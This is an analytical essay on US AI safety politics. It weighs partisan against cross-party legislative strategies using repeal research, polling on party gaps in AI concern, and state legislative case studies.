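Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) argued in *After Enactment* that a Congress is most likely to cut or end a programme when its party make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created the programme. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, they studied 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found more cuts and terminations after control of Congress changed party. A summary from the Niskanen Center puts the chance of a programme being altered or ended at 4% to 5% a year during its first decade, and the chance of termination at 1%. At 4% to 5% a year, about one programme in six would be altered or ended during a four-year presidential term.

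Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead examined major repeals between 1877 and 2012. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), partisan factors had the greatest effect on whether a repeal happened, and tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed. Ragusa still predicted in Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies* that Republicans would find it surprisingly hard to repeal Democratic laws after 2024. The history of the Affordable Care Act supports his prediction. The Act passed without a Republican vote, and opponents failed to repeal it, although they removed the penalty for going without insurance, as *After Defeat* recounts.

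The Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, had a more mixed fate. Democrats passed it in August 2022 without any Republican votes, using the budget procedure. Republicans used the same procedure in July 2025 to cut it back. They ended three tax credits for electric vehicles, worth about $190bn over nine years according to official estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). New wind and solar projects lost their credits unless construction began by early July 2026 or they produced electricity before 2028.

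Much of the rest survived. The Congressional Research Service estimates that a credit for manufacturing clean energy parts will cost about half as much as before. Republicans kept the credit for existing nuclear plants, made one for reusing captured carbon more generous, and extended another for clean fuels by two years. Early proposals would have abolished all the credits, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Where America’s Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026), but congressional Republicans pushed to keep many of them. Eighteen House Republicans had warned the speaker against full repeal in an August 2024 letter, partly because companies were already building factories in their districts.

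Opponents of partisan campaigns can point out that the Inflation Reduction Act lost its best-known provisions within three years. The left-leaning Roosevelt Institute cites a Princeton model in which American emissions in 2035 will be only 25% below their 2005 level, rather than 40% to 44% below it under Biden's policies. In another model the loss is much smaller, with a cut of 41% rather than 45%. Defenders can reply that no Republican was offering a climate law of this size. In the three years from 2022, companies announced $695bn of clean investment, 2.4 times as much as in the previous three, and a later Congress cannot easily undo investment in factories that are already running.

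An AI safety law would have fewer natural defenders than the climate law, because it would impose duties on companies and hand out little money. Few Republicans would have factories in their districts that depended on it. But it would be harder to repeal, because safety standards mostly would not fit in a budget bill and repealing them would normally take 60 Senate votes. Democrats would lose that protection if they abolished the filibuster to pass the standards without Republican votes, because a later Republican majority could then repeal them with 51 votes.

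### The case for partisan champions

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, doubts that partisan support makes the other side more hostile to a cause once it is as prominent and popular as regulating AI companies now is. He agrees that it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety. But he argues that taking up a popular cause makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse. In his view, attacks from the other party then hurt a leader who resists the cause, which gives that leader a reason to change position.

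Lovely thinks Trump may be the only person whose agreement is necessary and sufficient for a freeze on frontier development. Persuading Trump would probably take a dramatic rise in public attention, and many of the largest audiences belong to partisan figures. Lovely wants loud partisans on both sides, so he also wants advocates to fund and support right-wing groups that worry about AI risk. Such a campaign could draw on existing public concern, since 64% of Americans in a September poll reported by AP thought AI was developing too fast.

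His main evidence is that Trump backed down twice in his second term, over tariffs and over the immigration operation in Minneapolis, after intense partisan criticism of unpopular policies. The tariff example is only partly convincing. Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025 and suspended most of the higher rates a week later, after shares and government bonds had fallen sharply. Democrats had attacked the tariffs, but investors probably influenced the timing more. A smaller retreat that November fits Lovely's account better. Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods shortly after Democrats won several elections fought over the cost of living. Many tariffs remain, and Mesa lists rolling them back among Schumer's plans for his first 100 days.

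Financial markets would also push the other way on AI. AP reports that Trump sees the industry as an engine of the stock market. Lovely concedes that it would be exceedingly difficult to get him to do something he thinks will hurt share prices.

Federal agents shot and killed two American citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis in January 2026. The administration announced the end of the operation the following month. Democrats led the criticism and the administration still retreated, which supports Lovely's argument. But the shootings were on video, and several Republican senators called for an investigation after the second death. Trump was facing criticism from both parties, so the case does not show that pressure from one party is enough.

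Lovely's third example is the southern border. He says Republican criticism of President Biden's unpopular policy did not make Biden want a looser one, and he is right, since Biden restricted asylum claims in June 2024. The longer history supports Lovely less, because Democrats moved away from tough border enforcement during Trump's first term, when it was his signature cause. At a debate in 2019, most of the party's presidential candidates on stage raised their hands for making unauthorised crossings a civil offence. Democrats came back to tougher enforcement years later, after the issue had begun to lose them votes. Advocates who expect dangerous AI within a few years may not have time to wait for a similar reversal.

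All three examples concern leaders who were already doing something unpopular and could stop. Getting Congress to pass a new law is harder, even with overwhelming public support. In 2013, when polls found that around nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for more gun sales, a bill to require them got 54 votes in the Senate, short of the 60 it needed. A narrower gun law passed in 2022, after a school massacre in Texas, with 15 Republican senators voting for it. Public attention helped, as Lovely would expect, but the bill still needed Republican votes.

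A partisan campaign has better prospects in the states, where Democrats often need no Republican votes. California and New York already have frontier safety laws, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more states in November. But Congress could override state laws. When Republicans tried to freeze state AI laws in 2025, nearly every Republican senator voted to drop the idea. They might vote differently if they saw those laws as a Democratic programme.

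### Whether climate is the right comparison, and the allies on the left

The fear that AI safety will become partisan draws heavily on the example of climate change. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues that climate campaigners had a message with universal appeal and still lost the support of the political right. It says bipartisan support is unstable because opponents who benefit when an issue stalls will keep trying to tie it to one party.

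Sceptics think this comparison assumes, without showing, that partisanship caused climate policy to fail. Climate change divides voters less in many other countries, and emissions policy has been difficult there too, so cost and vested interests may explain more of the failure than party does. Clean energy also kept growing in the United States while the parties fought, partly because solar panels and batteries became cheap, which gave people who didn't care about the climate a reason to buy them. Safe AI might become cheap too. If it stays expensive, companies will adopt it only when governments make them, and losing the support of half the legislature will matter more than it did for solar power.

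One commenter on the essay argued that safety-minded people had been "allergic to the left" and so lacked its suspicion of commercial motives, which led many to join the laboratories and help them race. The commenter thought that courting a right that favours industry and military power meant missing allies who already wanted to restrain AI companies. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which is nearly the opposite of thinking it could kill everyone. The author added that Republican support matters most to people who expect dangerous AI soon, since Republicans would hold the presidency until 2029 whatever happened in the midterms.

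The evidence on either side is mostly impressions. Nobody seems to have counted the allies lost. Sanders and Casar have since introduced the strongest bill in Congress, so courting Republicans evidently did not drive the left away altogether.

### A worked comparison with invented numbers

Putting numbers on the two strategies helps show where people disagree. These numbers are invented only to show how the calculation works. A law scores 100 if it is certain to pass, does everything legislation could do about the danger, and is certain to last. A cross-party campaign has a 30% chance of passing a compromise with a strength of 40, which has a 90% chance of surviving the next change of government. A one-party campaign has a 10% chance of passing a law with a strength of 90, which has a 50% chance of surviving.

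Multiplying the three numbers gives each strategy's expected value:

- Cross-party: 30% × 40 × 90% = 10.8
- One-party: 10% × 90 × 50% = 4.5

The one-party campaign would match the compromise if its chance of passage rose from 10% to 24%, or if negotiators weakened the compromise from 40 to about 17. Whether the one-party law survives matters less than one might expect from the debate about repeal. Even if it were certain to last, it would score only 9, because it is so unlikely to pass.

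A law protects people until its repeal, so this simple version is wrong to treat a repealed law as worthless. How much this error matters depends on how much of the danger arrives before the next change of government.

| Share of the danger that comes before the change | Cross-party score | One-party score | One-party chance of passage needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 4.5 | 24% |
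| Half | 11.4 | 6.8 | 17% |
| All | 12.0 | 9.0 | 13% |

Whether the law lasts matters less if the danger comes early, so an early danger seems to favour the partisan strategy. That comparison uses the table's 10% chance of passage, which is too high for a bill that only Democrats support while Trump has the veto. If the real chance is 1%, the partisan bill scores at most 0.9, against 12.0 for the cross-party campaign.

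The partisan strategy looks best if the danger comes mostly in the 2030s. Advocates could then build support among Democrats and wait for a Democratic president. If that gave them a 35% chance of passing the strong law after 2028, the strategy would score 15.8, higher than the compromise, even if the law had a 50% chance of later being repealed. Advocates could also take the compromise in 2027 and try for the stronger law in 2029. The reverse order is harder, because after two years of seeing AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republicans would probably still see it that way when advocates needed their support.

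Lovely would object that the calculation treats the two strategies as separate. If partisan pressure got Trump to accept a law with a strength of 90, Republicans would share responsibility for it, and it might have the same 90% chance of surviving as the compromise. Pressure would then need to succeed only a little more than 13% of the time to beat the compromise. If Trump instead acted by executive order, which his successor could revoke as easily as he revoked Biden's, the chance of survival might drop back to 50%, which would raise the break-even point to 24%.

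The strength of the compromise is the hardest number to agree on. With these figures, advocates could give up more than half of the compromise's strength in exchange for Republican votes and still do better than a one-party campaign. People who believe that only a halt to frontier development would prevent a catastrophe will score a disclosure law near zero, so no number of Republican votes would make it worth having for them. Even moderates could score a weak federal law below zero if it also overrode the California and New York laws.

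## Measuring whether AI safety is becoming a party issue

Opinion polls can show Republican voters turning against AI safety before Republican legislators turn against it. The usual measure is the partisan gap, the difference between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to a question. A gap in a single poll is weak evidence that AI safety has become a party issue, because the parties have disagreed about government regulation for decades. A gap that grows or changes direction when pollsters repeat the question in the same words is stronger evidence.

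### Democrats are now the more worried party

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest-running data. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
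|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 45 | −14 |
| 2022 | 31 | 45 | −14 |
| 2023 | 46 | 59 | −13 |
| 2024 | 46 | 55 | −9 |
| 2025 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| 2026 | 56 | 49 | +7 |

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but Democrats are now the more worried party. Between 2023 and June 2026, Democratic concern rose by 10 points and Republican concern fell by 10, a 20-point swing. The gap between the parties is half the size it was in 2021, so anyone who ignored its direction would conclude that AI had become less partisan.

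The change came from the ends of the political spectrum. Concern among liberal Democrats rose from 45% to 63% over those three years, while concern among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly moved. We would expect this pattern if people were taking cues from party leaders, because committed partisans tend to follow politics closely and hear their leaders' views first. The timing fits too, since the largest one-year shift came between 2024 and 2025, when Trump returned to the White House. This evidence doesn't prove that party cues caused the change. Liberals may instead have disliked seeing technology executives beside Trump, or worried more about jobs.

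Worry about AI's effect on jobs has grown mainly among Democrats. In 2024, 58% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, the share was 75% among Democrats and 68% among Republicans.

Views of the companies have moved in the same direction. In Axios's annual Harris poll on corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic, which entered the poll in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point (The Washington Times, 2026). The small gap could mean that a company known for warning about AI appeals to both parties, or that few people know much about Anthropic. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that in October, 83% of Americans were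 unfamiliar with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

None of these questions is about catastrophe or loss of control. A parent who thinks chatbots are making children lazy and someone who expects human extinction both count as "more concerned than excited". The Pew figures show that general feelings about AI have come to differ by party, which is a reason to check whether the same is happening to views on safety.

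### Why the gap depends on the question

Several pollsters asked about AI risk in September and October 2026, when warnings from the laboratories were widely reported. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults ran from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives its results by how people voted in 2024, which leaves out non-voters and is not quite the same as party. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary that does not name its pollster, covers 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the AP-NORC results, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post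 and Ipsos.

| Answer | Poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| The risk of AI destroying humanity is moderate or greater | Politico | 72 | 61 | 11 |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 68 | 55 | 13 |
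| AI development should pause | Politico | 58 | 44 | 14 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | about 75 | about 50 | about 25 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 66 | 36 | 30 |

An advocate could use this table to argue that AI safety is barely partisan or that it already divides Americans badly by party. The gaps differ partly because some questions count mild concern and others count only strong concern. When University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers counted anyone who thought AI was at least "somewhat" risky for society, they got 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats, which leaves little room for a gap. Counting only "very serious" answers shows that Democrats feel more strongly. An equally small share of each party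 holds the most extreme view, that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

The party gap in a poll also depends on the subject of the question. Inequality was a Democratic theme long before ChatGPT, so answers to a question about AI and inequality partly reflect existing views on inequality. Hacking has no such partisan history, and majorities of both parties told the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll that AI posed a high risk of it. AP-NORC found that most Democrats and Republicans agreed that the government should keep AI under human control and protect workers. They differed on priorities already associated with one party, with Republicans caring more about growth and competing with China, and Democrats more about limiting environmental harm.

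China may be the most awkward of these for advocates. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises Politico's finding that 63% of Americans see a real possibility of AI destroying humanity but are split on whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind China. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead. But mentioning China does not always push Republicans away from regulation. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats. In the Napolitan question, the alternative to Chinese leadership was lightly regulated companies, which many Republicans distrust, whereas in Politico's it was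 slowing down. The six months between the two polls may also have mattered.

Questions about the president produce a larger gap between the parties than most questions about AI. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of his handling of AI policy, a gap of 36 points. The gap on his overall job performance was about twice as large, with 77% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approving.

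### How to invent a trend by accident

In August 2023, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey in which 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In April 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported that 53% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats believed AI would threaten humanity's future. In an October 2026 ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction. Plotting the answers to these three questions on one chart would make Republican fear appear to have fallen from 78% to 24% in three years.

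Most of that fall comes from the wording. Many people who think AI *could someday* be a threat would not call the risk *high*. In Politico's poll, taken a few weeks before ABC's, 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. The direction of the gap is more believable than the size of the fall, because it matches Pew's and that of a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll. Business Insider reported that 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a risk to civilisation.

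Small differences in wording can also mislead. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives a figure of 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May, while AP-NORC's autumn figure was 64%. Alarm was rising over the summer, so the lower figure probably does not mean that Americans had become less worried. In a separate poll, Fox News asked about the *use* of AI rather than its development and got 6 in 10. Pollsters also survey different groups, such as all adults or likely voters, and reach them in different ways.

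Statistical adjustment can also hide a gap between the parties. Eichen and colleagues found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favoured strict regulation, but that party made no significant difference after adjusting for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. Ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States. If Republicans oppose a rule because they are conservative, their votes are just as hard to win, so the unadjusted 12-point gap is more useful to an advocate counting votes.

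### Before and after the president's posts

The best way to test whether Trump's mid-September posts changed opinion would be for a pollster to ask Republicans an identically worded question about AI safety just before and just after the posts. No published poll does exactly this. The closest is a question from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, about whether people view AI favourably.

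*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported Navigator results dated 14 September, in which 47% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 48% unfavourably. By 1 to 5 October, the figures were 54% and 39%. Republicans' net view of AI therefore improved by 16 points in about three weeks, as might be expected if they were following Trump.

There are good reasons to doubt that explanation. Republicans' net view of AI was 17 points positive in December 2025 and 15 points positive in October, so September may have been a brief dip caused by the warnings. The net view among all Americans also rose by 10 points. Republicans could account for that whole rise only if they made up more than 60% of the sample, so other people must have warmed to AI too, and Trump is unlikely to have persuaded many of them. The White House summit with AI companies also took place between the two polls.

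Chance could explain much of the rest. A national poll of 1,000 people might include 400 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points on a single percentage. The margin is about 10 points on a net figure (favourable minus unfavourable) and about 14 on the change in a net figure between two polls, so a 16-point shift only just exceeds it.

Navigator Research's question about regulation is more useful to advocates. *Views of AI and data centers* found that 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI in December 2025. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the October figures at 74% and 61%. Support rose in both parties, but it rose more among Democrats, so the gap grew from 4 points to 13. Republicans can evidently like AI and still want more rules for it. With 400 people from each party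 in each poll, the margin of error on a change in the gap is about 10 points, so even this 9-point increase could be chance.

Republican support for regulation had therefore not collapsed by early October. It may still have fallen a little, because it could have risen above 61% over the summer and dropped back after the posts. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) provides a better baseline, because it asked twice before the posts whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. In February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said it had done too little (the sample of 1,330 included 654 Democrats and 510 Republicans). In June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said so. A third round with the same wording would show whether Republicans kept moving towards regulation after their leader mocked the people asking for it.

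Many Republicans may not have absorbed the message yet. In *Trump and AI*, a poll of voters taken while the posts were still news, 42% of Republicans were unsure what they thought of Trump's handling of AI. Only 42% thought he put innovation ahead of safety, 28% thought the opposite, and the rest did not know. A party cue cannot have its full effect while so many of the party's voters are unsure what it is. The posts cannot explain the 20-point swing in answers to Pew's question, because Pew finished its last survey three months before the posts.

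### Which party voters trust on AI

People who associate an issue with a party usually have an opinion about which party handles it better, but many still have no such opinion on AI. In October, 44% of Americans told Navigator Research that they trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a July midterm report that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. The Washington Times (2026) described similar distrust of both parties in a March NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters.

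Polls differ on which party voters prefer on AI. Democrats led by 51% to 46% in April in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, a poll of 1,001 registered voters. Republicans led by 42% to 40% in a New York Times/Siena poll in September, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. Both leads were within the margin of error, though AI was the only issue in the Times poll on which Republicans led. Almost everyone in the Fox poll chose a party, and 84% of Republicans chose their own. People without a real opinion probably chose the party they usually support, so a poll that records "neither" is a better guide to whether voters associate the issue with one party.

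Navigator's figures suggest that Democrats are beginning to gain an advantage on AI. In December 2025, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more. By October, the shares were 32% and 23%, with most of the Democratic gain coming from people who had trusted neither party or had been unsure. The later report describes the choice as between Democrats and "Trump and Republicans". If Navigator added Trump's name to the question after December, some of the change may reflect his unpopularity. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

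A Democratic lead on AI safety should worry AI safety advocates because it would give Democrats a reason to campaign on the issue and Republicans a reason to treat the issue as an attack.

Opinion may also move quickly, because few people have had a reason to settle their views. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Navigator Research found that the share of respondents who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. As AI becomes more prominent, more voters will hear where their party stands.

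### Legislators and local officials

A simple measure of partisanship in a congressional vote is the percentage of Democrats who voted yes minus the percentage of Republicans who did. In House votes on banning assault weapons, this gap grew from about 48 points in 1994 to 97 points in 2022. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike the freeze on state AI laws, the only no vote came from a Republican, so the gap was about 2 points.

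That vote is weak evidence of agreement on frontier safety. The freeze would have covered every kind of state AI law, including those on deepfakes and children, and states that kept such laws would have lost access to $500m in federal funds. Eichen and colleagues note that 17 Republican governors opposed it. A governor could object to losing federal money and the power to regulate AI without fearing that humans will lose control of AI. Congress has not yet held a roll-call vote on a general frontier safety law, and party leaders tend to avoid votes on bills that divide their own members. Co-sponsor counts are available more often than votes, so they can serve as a measure until Congress holds one.

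The surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023 give a baseline from before AI safety became prominent. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of AI safety rules, but also of higher corporate taxes, wage subsidies, retraining and a universal basic income, so much of the gap would probably have appeared with any technology. Advocates should expect this kind of gap to persist. It would be more worrying if officials who once supported a particular safety rule stopped supporting it.

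### What to track

An organisation could track five figures at little cost. The alarm level given for each is a judgement, since nobody has studied AI politics long enough to test it.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | Democrats 56%, Republicans 49% (June 2026) | Gap above 15 points, with moderates moving too |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | Democrats 80%, Republicans 58% (June–July 2026) | Republicans below 50% |
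| Trust neither party on AI, or unsure (Navigator) | 44% (October 2026) | Below 30% |
| Republicans unsure about Trump's AI policy | 42% (September 2026) | Below 20%, with fewer Republicans putting safety first |
| Party gap in Senate votes on AI | 2 points (July 2025) | Above 50 points on a frontier safety bill |

The public polls don't regularly ask about the laws advocates want, such as compulsory audits or incident reports. An organisation could pay for a poll that asks the same question, in the same words, twice a year. For a 5-point change in Republican support to exceed the margin of error, each poll would need about 770 Republicans, which means roughly 1,900 people in an ordinary national sample. The organisation could also tell a random half of respondents that a Democratic senator had proposed the law, and the other half that a Republican had. If the gap in Republican support between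 the two halves grew with each poll, the senator's party would be influencing Republicans more, even if average support had not yet changed.

Advocates should be alarmed if Republican support for a specific safety measure falls in two successive polls while Democratic support holds or rises and fewer people say they trust neither party. It would be worse if moderates were shifting too, because the change would then have spread beyond the people who follow politics most closely. But advocates should start acting before Republican support falls. When the partisan gap on climate change opened in 1997, almost all of the change was among Democrats, and the steep drop among Republicans came about ten years later. Navigator's figures on AI regulation resemble that first stage, with Democrats up 11 points in ten months and Republicans up 2.

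## Choosing the problem to name and the words to use

Legislators, like the voters in the autumn 2026 polls, divide by party over some AI problems much more than others. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators about AI and then followed four AI laws through three legislatures. They describe four "partisan triggers", features of a bill that can set the parties against each other:

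- the problem definition, or account of what is wrong, such as secrecy or racial bias
- the policy tool, or what the law makes people do, such as giving notice or filing reports
- the stakeholders who testify for or against the bill
- the policy area that legislators think the bill belongs to, such as policing or education

AI was new enough that sponsors had some choice about all four. They could present a rule on facial recognition as a policing bill, a schools bill or a privacy bill. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". The choice matters because a bill tends to become part of whatever arguments the parties are already having about that policy area.

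### What state legislators thought

The researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. The parties mostly agreed that AI was a problem. Overall, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Given two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one describing AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern over the one saying those risks would not be too hard to address.

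They disagreed about how the government should respond. The survey distinguished hard governance (formal regulation) from soft governance (monitoring and incentives without formal rules).

| Preferred approach | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard governance | 67 | 38 |
| Soft governance | 33 | 53 |
| Companies regulate themselves | 0 | 8 |

Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's own AI expertise. But the parties didn't differ significantly on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, which 45% of all the legislators supported. Republicans seem to have objected less to requirements on companies than to a bigger government.

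The partisan gap also varied by policy area. In police work, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. For self-driving cars, which neither party had adopted as a cause, they were 28% and 31%. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* similarly found the parties further apart on AI policies than on AI's likely effects.

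Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The sample contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-point gap on hard governance would have a margin of error of about 17 points even in a random sample. The survey took place a year before ChatGPT came out. The direction of the results is believable because it matches what the parties say about regulation generally, but the exact figures are too uncertain to plan a campaign around.

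### Four laws in three states

In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on pretrial risk assessment, in which software estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, wanted public access to the documents behind the software and proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that the software could introduce racial bias. One legislator replied that the bias did not exist. A representative of the state's defence lawyers thought cash bail was the real injustice and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem".

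The supporters then switched to arguing that, whatever people thought about bias, nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each fact about a defendant. After the bill narrowly cleared the committee, they dropped the requirement to prove the software was free of bias and kept the right to inspect the documents, with no exception for trade secrets. The bill then passed unanimously in a Republican-dominated legislature.

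The bill had other advantages besides a new argument. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped to draft and amend it. The group's members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so they had a financial reason to want limits on the software. Some legislators who had opposed the bill also became interested when they heard about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions. The lawsuit made the bill look like a check on government software in general instead of another argument about criminal justice.

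The same year, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. One Republican, Representative Davidsmeyer, called it "a good, you know, personal protection bill" after confirming that it only made companies inform people. In 2021 legislators proposed an amendment for employers that rely entirely on AI to decide whom to interview in person. These employers would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state. The amendment included no fee, licence or penalty, and a Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". The amendment passed, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

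Colorado's 2021 bill on insurance pricing was about discrimination from the start. It required insurers to test their own systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against it or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour, and no academics took part. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

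A year later Colorado legislators took up facial recognition. Their bill temporarily stopped police and public schools from acquiring more of the technology, set interim rules and created a group to develop permanent ones. Racial discrimination came up again, but as one of several concerns. This time six academics testified, all in favour. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a company that sells the technology. A representative of the state's police chiefs supported a pause on new purchases. The bill passed with some Republican votes, including from legislators who had spoken against the insurance bill.

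These cases suggest that Republicans are easier to win over when the problem is secrecy than when it is racial bias. They do not show that wording alone changes votes, because Idaho's supporters changed what the bill did as well as how they described it, and the Illinois amendment introduced a new problem and a new duty together. Colorado's facial-recognition law was stricter than the insurance law, and its supporters talked about discrimination, yet it did better with Republicans. One likely reason is that it limited what the government could do with AI, as Idaho's law did, which appeals to conservatives who distrust the government. The insurance law and the Illinois amendment put duties on businesses instead. Frontier AI bills also put duties on businesses, so Illinois may be the better guide to how Republicans will react to them.

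The researchers studied only bills that passed between 2019 and 2022, so they could not see how often a partisan trigger stopped a bill from passing. None of the four laws was about catastrophe. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that some of the agreement was shallow. Republicans may have accepted notice requirements because the requirements implied approval of AI in hiring, while Democrats accepted them as a first step towards something stronger. The researchers think cooperation has since become harder because developers have learned to lobby and bills have become more demanding.

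Loss of control, like the secrecy problem in Idaho, comes from the technology itself, and the parties have not spent decades arguing about it. Requiring developers to be open about their safety practices still draws support from both parties. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counted nine state bills on this. Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and one had sponsors from both parties.

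### What six common terms suggest to each party

No published experiment has compared the main terms used in AI safety advocacy among voters of both parties while keeping everything else the same. The best available evidence is a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, described in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute's polling usually supports the case for regulation. The table breaks down support for several measures by party.

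| Measure | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 88 | 83 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | 84 | 83 |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82 | 77 |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72 | 72 |
| Government-led safety standards | 67 | 61 |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 65 | 71 |
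| Export controls on AI | 61 | 72 |
| National-security testing by the government | 56 | 65 |

The word "safety" causes more trouble with Republican officials than with Republican voters. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". To some conservatives, "AI safety" means a Biden programme, or content moderation that they regard as censorship. Yet 72% of Republicans in the table supported mandatory safety testing, the same share as among Democrats. An advocate can therefore ask a Republican office for safety tests, but may do better not to present them as part of the AI safety agenda. Many Democrats take the word to cover discrimination and privacy as well, so using it can lead them to expect proposals on those issues too.

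The Trump administration is much more comfortable with the word "security". In June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier AI, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and then says that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. The order asks for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). So a Republican president who dislikes AI regulation was willing to expand oversight of frontier models on cybersecurity grounds.

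In the table, though, Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to national-security testing (65% against 56%), but safety testing had more support in both parties (72% in each). The two questions described different policies, so the word "security" may not be responsible for the difference, but the figures do not suggest that it wins extra Republican voters. It may lose Democrats who associate it with surveillance or the armed forces. The word also suggests criminals and foreign governments misusing AI, so an audience may not realise that the advocate is worried about the AI itself.

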